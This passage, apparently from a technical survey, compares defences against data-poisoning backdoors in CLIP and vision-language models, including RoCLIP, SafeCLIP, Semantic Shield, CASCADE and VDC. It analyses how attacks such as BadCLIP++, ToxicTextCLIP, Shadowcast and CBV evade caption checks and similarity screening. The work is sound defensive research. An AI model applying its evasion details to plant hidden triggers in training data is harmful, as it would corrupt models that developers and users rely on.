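At the two higher poisoning rates, most poisoned pairs already looked better matched than nearly all the clean ones. The model had learned the false captions faster than the true ones, probably because the same false association was repeated so often. Even at the lowest rate, deleting 85% of the poisoned pairs and 23.3% of the clean ones left the attack working more than half the time.

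A defender who trusts a public CLIP model can use it to avoid this problem. The three researchers developed two defences that work during training and need no such model.

### RoCLIP: giving the image another caption

RoCLIP, the first of these defences, keeps a pool of caption embeddings equal in number to 2% of the dataset, or 20,000 for a million pairs. In every third epoch, it ignores each image's own caption and uses the closest one in the pool instead. For an image embedding $x_i$ and a pool $P$, the replacement is

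$$t_i'=\arg\min_{t\in P}\|x_i-t\|.$$

Training then pulls the image towards $t_i'$. Suppose the deer image with a patch is captioned "An image of cat", and the pool contains "a deer at the edge of a forest". If the deer caption is closest, the model learns to connect this image with deer, and the patch gets no new link to cats. A clean photograph of a beach also loses its caption, but it will probably get another one about a beach. Captions from each new batch replace the oldest ones in the pool.

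The replacements are unreliable early in training, when the model has learned little about images or text. RoCLIP therefore uses the original captions in two of every three epochs. In every epoch, it also crops, flips, recolours and blurs the images at random, and makes small changes to the captions' wording.

RoCLIP re-pairs images with their closest captions, which separates the patch from the target only if the poisoned image is closer to some other caption than to those about the target. If the target is "cat" and the poisoned image really shows a cat, the closest caption will probably mention a cat as well, and re-pairing will keep the patch together with the target. The same happens once a model has learned the backdoor, because images with the patch are then close to cat captions whatever they show.

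With 150 poisoned pairs among a million, RoCLIP reduced a patch attack's success rate from 78% to 0%. In a model trained on 100,000 pairs, it also reduced the success rate of a label-consistent attack, whose captions fit their images, from 97.30% to 0.00%. The second result seems to contradict the explanation above, but RoCLIP's random changes to images and text may explain it. In an experiment with the patch attack, these changes alone reduced the success rate from 42.3% to 0.33%, and re-pairing alone reduced it to 0.67%. The label-consistent test used both, so it doesn't show that re-pairing alone can stop an attack with fitting captions.

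In the million-pair experiment, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.63%, but linear-probe accuracy, measured by training a simple classifier on the image embeddings, rose from 22.2% to 24.09%. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman credit the random changes with most of the improvement. Re-pairing in every second epoch gave stronger protection against targeted poisoning, cutting its success rate from 12.5% to 0%, but it also reduced zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30.1% to 21.3%.

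### SafeCLIP: learning from doubtful pairs separately

The second defence, SafeCLIP, tries to keep poisoned pairs away from the image-text loss from the start of training, rather than replacing captions. It does this because a poisoned pair can become indistinguishable from clean ones after a single epoch of ordinary training, even at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, as Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) note in *Better Safe than Sorry*.

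SafeCLIP first trains for five epochs without using the image-caption pairings. The loss pulls similar images together and, separately, similar captions together. The patched deer should end up near other deer, and "An image of cat" near other captions about cats. SafeCLIP then makes one pass with the ordinary CLIP loss, at a learning rate so low that each training step changes the model only slightly, so that matching groups of images and captions begin to line up.

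Without this pass, SafeCLIP classified 12.28% of the poisoned pairs as safe, because image and caption embeddings were not yet usefully related. The figure was 0.09% with one pass but rose to 6.8% with two, because the model had begun to learn the false pairings.

After the pass, SafeCLIP measures the cosine similarity of every pair and fits two bell curves to the results. It trusts a pair if the probability that its similarity belongs to the higher curve is above 0.9. The rest are doubtful. The training loss is

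$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}}(\text{trusted})+\mathcal L_{\text{separate}}(\text{doubtful}),$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{separate}}$ again compares images with images and captions with captions. A clean pair in the doubtful group therefore still teaches the model something about images and language, although it doesn't teach it which caption belongs to which image. After each epoch SafeCLIP scores all the pairs again and enlarges the trusted group by 1% of the data. In one experiment, it trusted 80% of the data after 64 epochs.

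Choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off as deletion. The table gives results for a targeted poisoning attack on a dataset of a million pairs, about 500 of them poisoned. The published rates only make sense as shares of the whole dataset, because the lowest rate would amount to less than one pair if it were a share of the trusted group.

| Probability needed for trust | Share of all pairs trusted at first | Poisoned pairs trusted |
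|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5.8% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 11.4% | about 4 |
| 0.70 | 29.0% | about 31 |
| 0.50 | 45.2% | about 63 |

On two smaller datasets, a threshold of 0.95 left less than 1% of the pairs trusted. SafeCLIP can start with very few trusted pairs because the others remain in training and can become trusted later, whereas a filter that deleted 88.6% of the data would remove those pairs permanently.

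SafeCLIP relies on mismatches between image and caption to sort the pairs. A deer image with a trigger patch and a cat caption gets a low similarity because the image and caption describe different animals. A patched cat image with a cat caption matches, so SafeCLIP is less likely to classify it as doubtful. When Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tested correctly captioned images with triggers, 94.5% landed in the doubtful group. This is only slightly better than random sorting, since 88.6% of all pairs were doubtful in the experiment above, which used the same dataset and the standard threshold. The attack success rate in a linear probe was still 0%. Yang and colleagues credit this partly to the random changes to images and partly to a step that matches each image with its nearest neighbour among other images, which stops the patched images from forming their own cluster.

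In the paper's main tests, SafeCLIP reduced the patch attack's success from 100% to 0% on Conceptual Captions and the blended attack's from 100% to 0.3%. These models were also trained from scratch. SafeCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 18.2%, compared with 19.4% without a defence. RoCLIP reached 5.8%, but it re-paired in every second epoch and trained for 24 epochs instead of 48, so the difference can't be attributed to the method alone.

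### Semantic Shield: checking the parts of the image

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP compare whole images with whole captions. Ishmam and Thomas, in *Semantic Shield*, break the comparison into smaller pieces. Before training, the language model Vicuna lists 25 visible features that might go with a caption. For "A dog is running in the park", these could include paws, fur and trees. Semantic Shield keeps the five that best match the image.

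The image encoder divides a picture into small regions, and its attention determines how much each region affects the final embedding. Semantic Shield trains the encoder to match regions with the listed features, and penalises attention to regions that match none of them. In a photograph of a dog, this should remove most of a checkered patch's influence but preserve that of the region with paws.

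Training also multiplies each pair's loss $\ell_i$ by a weight $\lambda_i$, which is higher when the image's regions match the features well. Suppose the patched deer has a loss of 10 with its cat caption. Vicuna might list whiskers and retractable claws, which no part of the deer matches. If the weight were 0.2, the pair would contribute only 2 to the training loss.

Semantic Shield's weighting relies on poisoned captions not matching their images, because the caption determines which features it checks for. If an image captioned as a cat does show a cat, features such as whiskers are present and the pair keeps a high weight. The attention penalty relies less on the caption being false. It can also reduce the influence of a patch on a correctly captioned image, as long as the patch doesn't resemble one of the listed features.

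Ishmam and Thomas tested this on two sets of captioned photographs, COCO and Flickr30k, with 0.01% of the data poisoned. They measured how often images with a trigger retrieved a caption about the target. The table gives the share of COCO images that had such a caption among their first ten results.

| Training | Patch | BPP, an almost invisible pattern | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.43% | 100% | 100% |
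| Matching regions with features | 21.90% | 50.12% | 88.38% |
| Attention penalty | 6.01% | 36.21% | 7.20% |
| Attention penalty and weights | 1.57% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty alone stopped most patch and warp attacks, but the weights provided much of the protection against BPP. The full method's success is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle captions that match their images. Ordinary retrieval stayed about as good on COCO. On Flickr30k with BPP, the share of searches that found the right image in the first ten results fell from 59.68% in a clean model to 56.32%.

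The captions in these datasets describe their pictures, so the experiments don't show how the weights would affect pairs with vague web captions. A clean photograph of a village captioned "Summer 2014" could get a low weight because the caption gives Vicuna little information. Ishmam and Thomas expect the same difficulty with charts and abstract text, and warn that an attacker might also target the language model through the caption.

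### Why two evaluations disagree

Chen et al. and Liang et al. both tested RoCLIP in 2026, with very different results. Liang et al. also trained models with SafeCLIP, but Chen et al. tested it only as a detector. When set to catch every poisoned pair, it also flagged an average of 61.93% of clean pairs. The table lists clean accuracy on ImageNet, followed by attack success.

| Attack | RoCLIP, Chen and colleagues | RoCLIP, Liang and colleagues | SafeCLIP, Liang and colleagues |
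|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 40.37% / 2.36% | 57.90% / 91.06% | 19.25% / 0.11% |
| Blended picture | 44.81% / 0.33% | 57.95% / 88.81% | 17.41% / 0.00% |
| Warp | 49.03% / 0.67% | 57.99% / 63.46% | 17.35% / 0.02% |
| Periodic signal | 45.26% / 4.23% | 57.91% / 52.17% | 16.46% / 0.03% |
| BadCLIP | 49.18% / 47.20% | 57.91% / 90.13% | 16.34% / 0.12% |

Without a defence, the attacks were about equally strong. The patch worked 100% of the time for Chen and colleagues and 97.00% of the time for Liang and colleagues. Both groups used CLIP with the same type of image encoder and "banana" as the target. Both also report training for ten epochs with batches of 128 and the same low learning rate. Liang and colleagues state that they started from a pretrained CLIP, and the accuracy figures imply that Chen and colleagues did too.

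Chen and colleagues used more data, about 3.3 million pairs with some 16,500 poisoned, compared with 500,000 pairs with 1,500 poisoned. The extra poisoned pairs should have made RoCLIP's task harder, so they can't explain the better result. But the larger dataset means six to seven times as many training steps per epoch, which would give re-pairing more opportunity to change the model.

The clean accuracies support this explanation. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, RoCLIP barely affected clean accuracy or the patch backdoor. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it removed the backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by about 18 percentage points. Tests in the RoCLIP paper suggest that more frequent re-pairing could have had the same effect, but neither explanation has been confirmed.

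It is also unclear where Chen and colleagues' figures come from. They report rerunning the rival defences with the official code, but their attack success rates under RoCLIP for the blended, warp and label-consistent attacks (0.33%, 0.67% and 0.00%) are identical to those in the original RoCLIP paper, which came from models trained from scratch on 100,000 pairs. Their undefended rate for the label-consistent attack, 83.58%, also matches the one Bansal and colleagues published. This could be coincidence, but if they copied the figures, part of the disagreement is between results from small new models and results from large pretrained ones. Until someone settles this, a defender who fine-tunes a pretrained CLIP shouldn't count on RoCLIP to stop a backdoor.

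In Liang and colleagues' test, SafeCLIP held all thirteen attacks to success rates of 0.37% or less, but its clean accuracy was only 15% to 21%. Poison can't be the main cause of the low accuracy, because SafeCLIP reached just 20.94% when trained on clean data. Low accuracy alone doesn't explain why the attacks failed either. In SafeCLIP's own paper, an undefended model with 19.4% accuracy had a patch backdoor that worked every time.

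The 20.94% is close to the 18.2% that SafeCLIP reached in its own paper, training from scratch on about 3 million pairs. Liang and colleagues may therefore have compared a model trained from scratch with pretrained ones, in which case most of the apparent drop is due to the missing pretraining. Or they may have applied SafeCLIP to a pretrained CLIP and damaged it. SafeCLIP trains on images and captions separately for the first five epochs, so nothing in the training loss during that time preserves the match between them that pretraining created.

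A defender who trains from scratch with SafeCLIP might lose only about one percentage point of ImageNet accuracy, as in SafeCLIP's own paper. One who already has a good CLIP model could lose most of its accuracy, and would do better to use that model to filter the data. Training time may matter too. In SafeCLIP's own paper, an epoch takes about 1.1 times as long as an ordinary one, but Chen and colleagues needed more than 41 hours to train with SafeCLIP and nearly 14 with RoCLIP, while CASCADE added 12 minutes.

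## Results when poisoned captions fit their images

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that replace the caption with one about the target. A few studies have also run caption checks on poisoned pairs that are harder to tell from clean ones, and the checks usually did worse. But only one attack in these studies is designed to use entirely true captions. The others use captions that are partly or completely false, and some of those pairs match only by CLIP's similarity score.

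| Attack | Typical poisoned pair | Does the caption fit, for a person? | Caption checks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | Banana with a trigger, and its own caption about a banana | Yes, if the caption is unchanged | Similarity scoring, CASCADE |
| BadCLIP++ | Deer with a trigger, and its own caption with a banana added | Partly | VDC |
| BadCLIP | Deer with a trigger, and a natural description of bananas | No | Similarity scoring, CASCADE, VDC |
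| Attacks that Chen and colleagues aimed at CASCADE | Deer with a trigger, and a caption about bananas | No | CASCADE |

### The label-consistent attack

"Label-consistent attack" is another name for the clean-label banana attack of Bansal and colleagues. Chen and colleagues included a version of it among their nine attacks. The table compares this attack with the ordinary patch and with BadCLIP. "Clean flagged" is the share of clean pairs that a check flags when it is set to catch every poisoned pair.

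| Attack | Similarity scoring, AUROC | Similarity scoring, clean flagged | CASCADE, AUROC | CASCADE, clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.9964 | 34.11% | 0.9999 | 3.54% |
| Label-consistent | 0.7864 | 40.26% | 0.9453 | 11.51% |
| BadCLIP | 0.9010 | 64.77% | 0.9358 | 15.44% |

With similarity scoring, a typical label-consistent pair was much harder to detect than a typical patch pair. On average, 21% of clean pairs looked more suspicious than a label-consistent pair, compared with 0.36% for a patch pair. The share of clean pairs flagged was only slightly higher for the label-consistent attack because that figure depends on the single poisoned pair that is hardest to detect, and those pairs were about equally hard in the two attacks.

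Together, the two figures limit what a threshold can achieve. Suppose a screener is willing to flag 10% of the clean pairs by mistake, and let $s$ be the share of poisoned pairs that this catches. At best, each caught pair has 10% of clean pairs ahead of it, and each missed pair has 40.26%. The average has to be 21.36%, so

$$0.2136\le 0.10\,s+0.4026\,(1-s),\qquad\text{which gives } s\le 0.62.$$

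Similarity scoring would therefore miss at least 38% of the label-consistent pairs. The same kind of calculation for the patch gives a miss rate below 4%.

### Were the captions really true?

Even an AUROC of 0.7864 is surprisingly high for captions that are true. If the trigger didn't affect the score, poisoned pairs would score like clean pairs about bananas, and the AUROC would be around 0.5 or lower, since a caption that names a visible object fits its image better than many web captions do. But every poisoned pair scored below about 60% of the clean pairs, so something must have lowered their similarity.

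The trigger may have been the cause. Bansal and colleagues found that a trigger shifts an image's embedding even in a clean model, which could move the image away from its caption.

Or the captions may not have been the original ones. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they adapted the attack to captions. In their general description of the attacks, the attacker replaces each caption with a template sentence about the target, and they mention no exception. Conceptual Captions also may not have enough captions containing "banana". Poisoning 0.5% of the dataset would take about 16,500 pairs, but Bansal and colleagues refer to "the 1500 images" with "banana" in their captions, which suggests that there are few others.

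CASCADE's result raises the same doubt. Its second stage compares captions with those of the 100 pairs that have the largest mismatch. If the poisoned captions fit their images, these 100 pairs would probably include at most one poisoned pair, because only one pair in 200 is poisoned and nothing would make the mismatch in those pairs unusually large. The second stage would then compare banana captions with a random collection of mismatched captions, and an AUROC of 0.9453 would be hard to explain. Chen and colleagues report the number of poisoned pairs among the 100 for their eight other attacks, but not for this one.

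Most likely, many of these pairs did have a measurable mismatch, whatever the cause. CASCADE would probably do worse on poisoned captions that fit their images as well as ordinary captions do.

### Detecting the topic instead of the poison

CASCADE's second stage doesn't use the images, so it can't distinguish a poisoned picture of a volcano from a clean one if both have the caption "a volcano at sunset". At best, it can flag every image-text pair about volcanoes.

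The usual measurements would hardly show this. Suppose a dataset of 3 million pairs has 5,000 clean pairs about volcanoes and 1,500 poisoned ones. Flagging all of them gives an excellent true positive rate of 100% and false positive rate of 0.17%, but a model trained on the remaining data might never learn what a volcano is. Since volcanoes are only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, failing on every volcano image would lower clean accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A screener should therefore check what the flagged captions are about as well as how many there are. If nearly every caption on one subject is flagged, the screener should then inspect the images, because the captions can't show which pairs are poisoned.

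CASCADE relies on its second stage against the label-consistent attack, which still succeeded 36.72% of the time with the first stage alone. With both stages, the success rate was 0.84% and clean accuracy was 55.11%, the lowest for any of the nine attacks.

### Captions that fit only according to CLIP

BadCLIP also survived CASCADE's first stage, although a person could easily spot its poisoned pairs. Liang and colleagues, who introduced the attack in a 2024 paper, gave the poisoned images natural descriptions of the target, such as "Bananas on a rustic table", when the pictures showed other things. BadCLIP survived because CLIP places its trigger close to descriptions of the target even before any poisoning.

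The trigger raises the similarity score that a clean CLIP model gives these poisoned pairs, which makes the score less reliable for detecting them. To catch them all, similarity scoring had to flag more clean data than it did for any other attack.

Of the 100 pairs that CASCADE ranked as most suspicious, 96.5% were poisoned, so some BadCLIP pairs had among the largest mismatches in the dataset. But enough other BadCLIP pairs passed the first stage to keep the backdoor working. Finding and removing a batch of obvious poisoned pairs therefore doesn't show that the rest were equally obvious.

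CASCADE's AUROC of 0.9358 for BadCLIP may also be unusually low. In other tests by Chen and colleagues, it was 0.993 with "volcano" as the target and 0.992 with "banana" and "airplane" as targets in the same dataset. It was 0.9932 when they poisoned 2% of the data instead of 0.5%. They don't explain why it was so much lower in the main test, and the difference is large enough that no single figure adequately represents CASCADE's performance on this attack.

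### Attacks aimed at CASCADE

Chen and colleagues also built three attacks to defeat their own detector. All three use a trigger that brings the image closer to the target's captions. Two also use more varied captions, which makes the poison harder to find by looking for repetition.

| Attack | AUROC | Clean flagged at full detection | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
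| Average of the nine ordinary attacks | 0.9867 | 5.79% | 80.37% | 0.12% |
| Changed trigger | 0.9577 | 8.76% | 90.26% | 8.49% |
| Changed trigger, paraphrased captions | 0.9475 | 10.99% | 82.43% | 9.60% |
| Changed trigger, new descriptions of the target | 0.9385 | 11.38% | 78.69% | 11.03% |

The average in the first row understates the decline because it includes the label-consistent attack and BadCLIP. The new attacks roughly doubled or tripled the number of false alarms compared with the other seven attacks. But they were no harder to detect than BadCLIP, which nobody designed with CASCADE in mind.

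Chen and colleagues conclude that CASCADE remains highly effective, which is a reasonable description of its detection scores but less so of the results for models trained on the filtered data. Those models still classified 8% to 11% of triggered images as the target, "banana". A clean model would give that label to about one ImageNet image in a thousand, so the backdoor was weakened but still worked. Clean accuracy, at 57.45% to 58.12%, would not have revealed it.

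More varied captions made the poison harder to detect but also weakened the attack. Chen and colleagues suggest that varied captions give the model a less consistent signal to learn from. Even with the most varied captions, the attack worked on more than three quarters of triggered images when there was no defence.

They also suggest that CASCADE's first stage held up because it compares each caption with a text embedding from a separate captioning network, while the changed trigger was aimed at CLIP's embeddings. If that is right, it supports the advice to judge data with a model other than the one under attack. They don't test this explanation directly, and they give no results for plain similarity scoring on these three attacks. The closest published comparison is BadCLIP, where similarity scoring had an AUROC of 0.9010.

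### VDC on captions that are partly true

A vision-language model that answers questions about the picture might outperform a similarity score, since it can check each part of the caption separately. Liang and colleagues tested VDC, which works this way, on Conceptual Captions data with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 500,000. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model than the one in the original VDC experiments, and asked five questions about each pair.

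VDC caught 85% to 89% of the poisoned pairs in each of nine attacks. The table shows the attacks with the highest and lowest of these rates, then the two attacks on which VDC did much worse. The last two columns apply the published rates to the whole dataset.

| Attack | Poison caught | Clean flagged | Poisoned pairs left | Clean pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 89.23% | 28.85% | about 160 | about 144,000 |
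| VL-Trojan | 85.33% | 26.67% | about 220 | about 133,000 |
| BadCLIP | 64.35% | 22.85% | about 535 | about 114,000 |
| BadCLIP++ | 58.21% | 29.43% | about 630 | about 147,000 |

VDC did poorly even on the ordinary patch attack. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on class labels, it had caught nearly all the poisoned images and flagged less than 5% of clean ones. Web captions are harder to turn into questions than a class label such as "flamingo", and a caption such as "Summer 2014" gives the model almost nothing to check. The threshold was not especially strict either, since VDC flagged only pairs that scored below 0.25. If the score is the share of fitting answers, as in the original method, a caption passed when two of its five answers fitted.

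The figures are also noisy. VDC flagged between 20.01% and 29.43% of the clean pairs, depending on the attack, even though nearly all of those pairs should be the same from one attack to the next. Liang and colleagues don't explain this variation. Differences of a few points between attacks mean little, but the drop from about 87% to 58% is too large to dismiss as noise.

BadCLIP++ keeps the image's original caption and adds text about the target, whereas the usual attack replaces the caption. The new caption is only partly true. If the caption for an image of a deer describes the deer and then mentions a banana, a person who checks the image won't find the banana.

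Because VDC averages over several questions, a pair can pass even when the banana in its caption is missing from the image. Suppose VDC's five questions check for a deer, a white background, a standing animal, a banana and a yellow banana. Three of the five answers fit the caption, so the pair scores 0.6 and passes easily. If the caption were swapped for one that mentions only a banana, all five questions would be about the banana and the score would probably be 0.

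The same effect may explain the result for BadCLIP. Its captions are wrong about the main subject, but a natural description may also mention something the picture does contain, such as a table or a leaf. This is only a guess, because Liang and colleagues don't report which questions VDC asked. The trigger may also have influenced Qwen's image encoder.

One remedy is to score a caption by its least supported claim instead of averaging over all its claims. A check that flags any caption naming an absent object would catch the deer caption with the added banana, but it would also flag many honest captions that mention things outside the picture. Even with a lenient threshold, VDC flagged at least a fifth of the clean data, so this stricter rule would be more useful for ranking pairs for inspection than for deleting them automatically.

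For BadCLIP++, only about 870 of some 148,000 flagged pairs would be poisoned, or 0.6%, compared with 0.3% of the whole dataset. Liang and colleagues don't report how well the attack works after screening with VDC. But every attack in the table would still have more than 75 poisoned pairs left, and 75 can be enough for a backdoor.

### How much do the captions matter?

BadCLIP++ also survived defences that use similarity to find suspicious pairs during training. One of them, UBT, makes the model unlearn the pairs it flags. In tests by Liang and colleagues, UBT held twelve other attacks to success rates of 4.33% or less, but BadCLIP++ still succeeded 98.67% of the time. With RoCLIP, its success rate was 97.05%. SafeCLIP stopped BadCLIP++ and the other attacks, but again the resulting model had very low clean accuracy.

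The captions may not fully explain the large contrast under UBT, because BadCLIP++ also has a different trigger and was designed to survive later training. In a separate experiment, Liang and colleagues changed only the captions of the original BadCLIP, adding the target to the original text. This lowered its success rate from 98.81% to 63.22% with no defence, and from 89.60% to 23.95% after CleanCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes the model on clean data. The complete BadCLIP++ attack reached 99.99%, so its other parts more than made up for the weaker captions.

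The success rate also depended heavily on how the attacker added the extra text to the caption, ranging from 0.03% to 91.82% across six methods. Bansal and colleagues' clean-label attack was weaker than the same patch with swapped captions, and the attacks on CASCADE were also weaker when their captions were more varied. In these experiments, captions that were harder to flag made the backdoor harder to learn. This gives a defender only a little protection, because several of the attacks remained strong.

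### Fluent captions that describe something else

*ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts its trigger in the text, whereas the attacks above put theirs in the image. When a search query contains a certain word or sentence, the model returns pictures of boats, regardless of the rest of the query. Each poisoned pair is a photograph of a boat and a fluent caption about something else, with the trigger added at the end.

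These captions don't fit their images. Their quality depends on the language and on how well the details suit the thing described. Yao and colleagues compared them with randomly chosen captions that had the same triggers. The table shows how often a boat was the first search result for queries with a trigger, after training on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. Without an attack, a boat came first 0.38% of the time.

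| Defence | Word, random captions | Word, ToxicTextCLIP | Sentence, random captions | Sentence, ToxicTextCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.13% | 92.66% | 64.41% | 98.68% |
| RoCLIP | 37.85% | 48.21% | 57.82% | 91.15% |
| SafeCLIP | 13.63% | 29.72% | 20.17% | 60.96% |
| CleanCLIP | 66.65% | 90.66% | 56.29% | 86.63% |

The attack worked better with selected captions than with random ones under every defence. SafeCLIP was the most effective of the three defences and the only one that sorts pairs by how well image and caption match. That fits with the captions being false, but short training may also have helped. Yao and colleagues trained with SafeCLIP for only ten epochs, far fewer than in the SafeCLIP paper, and a model that has had little time to learn ordinary associations may not have learned the false ones either. They don't report clean accuracy under the defences, which would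 help to settle this.

ONION, a defence that checks captions without their images by searching for words that don't belong, found only about 3.2% of the poisoned samples with the trigger sentence. The poisoned captions were also more natural than the original web texts as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. Perplexity averaged 408.89 for the poisoned captions and 755.27 for the original texts, so a filter for unnatural writing would remove clean captions first.

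None of this shows that an agreement check would miss ToxicTextCLIP. Yao and colleagues tested neither similarity scoring with a clean CLIP model nor VDC. Either should fairly easily catch a photograph of a boat paired with a caption about a kitchen. SafeCLIP is not a good substitute for them because it scores pairs with the same model that is being trained on the poisoned data. Yao and colleagues recommend checking whether the things a caption mentions are visible in the image, but they did not test this.

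### False captions with normal similarity scores

The clearest evidence that a false caption can get a normal similarity score comes from *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026), a study of systems that answer questions by first retrieving relevant images and their captions from a database. The attacker changes or adds captions in the database and leaves the images alone. No model trains on these captions, so the attack is not a backdoor, and the weights contain no hidden behaviour for a trigger to activate. Once someone deletes the false entry, the system can no longer retrieve it.

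The false captions stay on the subject of the image but contain a claim that leads to a wrong answer, so they partly fit the image. The attack also accepts only captions whose similarity to the image is high enough. Edemacu and Shokri compared the similarity scores of true and false captions for the same images, using four embedding models, including CLIP and SigLIP. The scores overlapped almost completely with all four, so a screener could not have reliably separated true captions from false ones by moving the threshold or choosing another of these models.

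The false captions also reduced accuracy on 2,511 questions about web images from 38.3% to 7.9% when CLIP did the search and LLaVA answered. The highest reported attack success rate was 91.6%, on a smaller set of questions. This measure overstates the attack's success because it counts any answer that appears in the false caption. In one setting, the system retrieved the false caption for only 11.4% of questions, but 25.4% of answers counted as successes.

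These results don't give a detection rate for any backdoor, and similar captions might not be able to plant one. They do show that a similarity score measures whether a caption is about what the image shows, rather than whether every detail is true. A caption that names the right building but gives the wrong year for its opening will probably have an embedding close to that of the true caption. Edemacu and Shokri suggest comparing captions with individual regions of the image. That could expose a false claim about the door's colour, but the year would still need to be checked against another source.

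## Results when poisoned answers are plausible

Data for fine-tuning a vision-language model are usually of higher quality than captions collected from the web, so an absurd answer such as "A wallet." stands out more, and an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has more reason to use plausible text. Shadowcast, CBV and Phantasia all do this, in different ways. All three describe their attacks as hard to detect, but only some of those claims are based on experiments.

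### Shadowcast: text that fits what a person sees

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presented an early attack of this kind on vision-language models. The attack makes a model describe one subject as if it were another.

| Poisoned pair, as a person sees it | What the model later gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Joe Biden, with text that names him | Calls Donald Trump Joe Biden |
| A low-fuel light, described correctly | Mistakes a check-engine light for it |
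| A nutritious meal, described as healthy | Describes junk food as healthy |
| A healthy activity, described as good for the body | Says the same of children playing video games |

The images contain changes too faint for a person to notice, but these changes make the model's image encoder represent the picture of Biden similarly to a picture of Trump. The model therefore learns the wrong name for Trump.

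Shadowcast needs no trigger added after training, because ordinary photographs of Trump set off the poisoned answers. It is therefore closer to the targeted poisoning of Carlini and Terzis than to a typical backdoor, although it affects a whole subject instead of a single image. Ordinary testing can expose it if the tester happens to try the affected subject.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean image descriptions together with the poisoned pairs, and tested each attack on 200 new images. As few as 50 poisoned pairs, about 1.4% of the combined data, were enough for an attack to work. The attack also worked when the attacker had prepared the images with a different vision-language model. It still worked despite random changes to the images during training and despite image compression, so a defender can't count on recompressing the images to remove the poison.

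Xu and colleagues describe the pairs as undetectable by human inspection, but a model might still detect a mismatch. If its image encoder also represents the picture of Biden as Trump, the name "Joe Biden" will be a poor match for the image. The attack's success across models suggests that different encoders make similar errors on these images, so an agreement check might flag some of the pairs. But a person who then reviewed the flagged pairs would see nothing wrong and would probably put them back.

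Any method would find the pairs about food harder to judge, because whether a meal is healthy is partly a matter of opinion and the poisoned text describes a meal that does look nutritious.

### Two meanings of "clean-label"

Xu and colleagues call Shadowcast clean-label because every poisoned image looks ordinary and fits its text. *CBV* uses the term only for attacks that leave the existing captions unchanged. Shadowcast needs new text for its images, so *CBV* groups it with the "dirty-label" attacks, which alter the text.

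Shadowcast's pairs are consistent poisons by the definitions used here, but the attack is not clean-label. This distinction matters when a screener has a trusted copy of the original captions, because Shadowcast's text would differ from that copy and CBV's would not.

### CBV: captions left unchanged

The main experiment in *CBV* is designed to make a model say "dog" when an image with the trigger shows a person. The poisoned training images keep their original captions or answers. The table gives attack success rates at a poisoning rate of 5%. Its column for altered text covers four attacks but not Shadowcast. The earlier clean-label attacks were designed for image or video classifiers.

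| Model | CBV, captions | Earlier clean-label attacks, captions | Attacks with altered text, captions | CBV, answers to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.77% | 7.39–11.54% | 91.83–94.93% | 84.89% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.83% | 6.56–11.96% | 89.11–94.08% | 85.87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.12% | 7.23–12.46% | 89.15–93.79% | 83.58% |
| InstructBLIP | 87.71% | 9.52–14.58% | 88.45–94.81% | 85.55% |

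An attack that leaves the text unchanged can thus be almost as effective as one that changes it, although Bansal and colleagues' clean-label attack on CLIP was not.

The low rates for the earlier attacks may still be too high. *CBV* counts a success whenever the target word appears in the output, even in a correct caption for a woman walking her dog. The paper gives no rate for an unpoisoned model, so it is unclear how many of these successes were captions that correctly mentioned a dog. Correct captions can't explain CBV's own results, because it still succeeded in 84% to 88% of captions with other targets that rarely appear in such photographs, such as "jellyfish" for a car or "cactus" for a piano.

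CBV has to poison a fairly large share of the data. In LLaVA-1.5 it worked about 60% of the time at a poisoning rate of 2% and nearly 80% at 4%. *CBV* doesn't report how many examples these rates represent, so they are hard to compare with Shadowcast's 50 pairs or Carlini and Terzis's 300.

The attack also lowered the quality of ordinary captions, as measured by CIDEr. LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 131.20 to 121.08, but InstructBLIP's fell only from 132.43 to 131.31. The attacks with altered text caused similar declines, so a defender couldn't tell from a lower score which kind of attack had taken place.

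### The defences tested against CBV

*CBV* reports tests of four defences:

- **Fine-pruning** removes part of the network in the hope of removing the backdoor with it. Pruning up to 10% left the attack unaffected, and by then the model's ordinary performance had begun to fall.
- **TIJO** tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. It detected only about 30% of the backdoors.
- **STRIP** blends an input with other images and checks whether the model's output stays unusually stable. The scores for clean and triggered inputs largely overlapped.
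- **Neural Cleanse** looks for an unusually small change that would make a model produce the target. Its anomaly scores stayed well below the usual threshold.

The last of these results is hard to interpret. Neural Cleanse was made for classifiers and scores each class, but *CBV* reports scores for individual samples and doesn't explain how the method was adapted to captions.

All four defences examine a trained model or the inputs it receives. None compares a training image with its caption, and the appendix, which contains the STRIP and Neural Cleanse tests, adds no such check. *CBV* still argues that mismatched text makes earlier attacks easy to detect, and that its own poisoned data are exceptionally difficult to find by standard data inspection. The paper infers this from the unchanged captions and reports no detection rate for either kind of data.

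### Would an agreement check miss CBV?

The caption was written for the original photograph, and a person still sees the same scene in the altered version. So VDC's questions about the visible content would probably get answers that fit the caption.

The case is weaker for a CLIP similarity score. The changes are concentrated in the parts of the image that matter most to its content. The altered images averaged 0.71 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1. They are also meant to resemble a different image that contains the trigger in CLIP's embedding space. Moving an image's embedding towards that of another image could move it away from its own caption's embedding. This may be why similarity scoring detected the label-consistent attack on CLIP better than chance, although the captions were supposed to fit the images.

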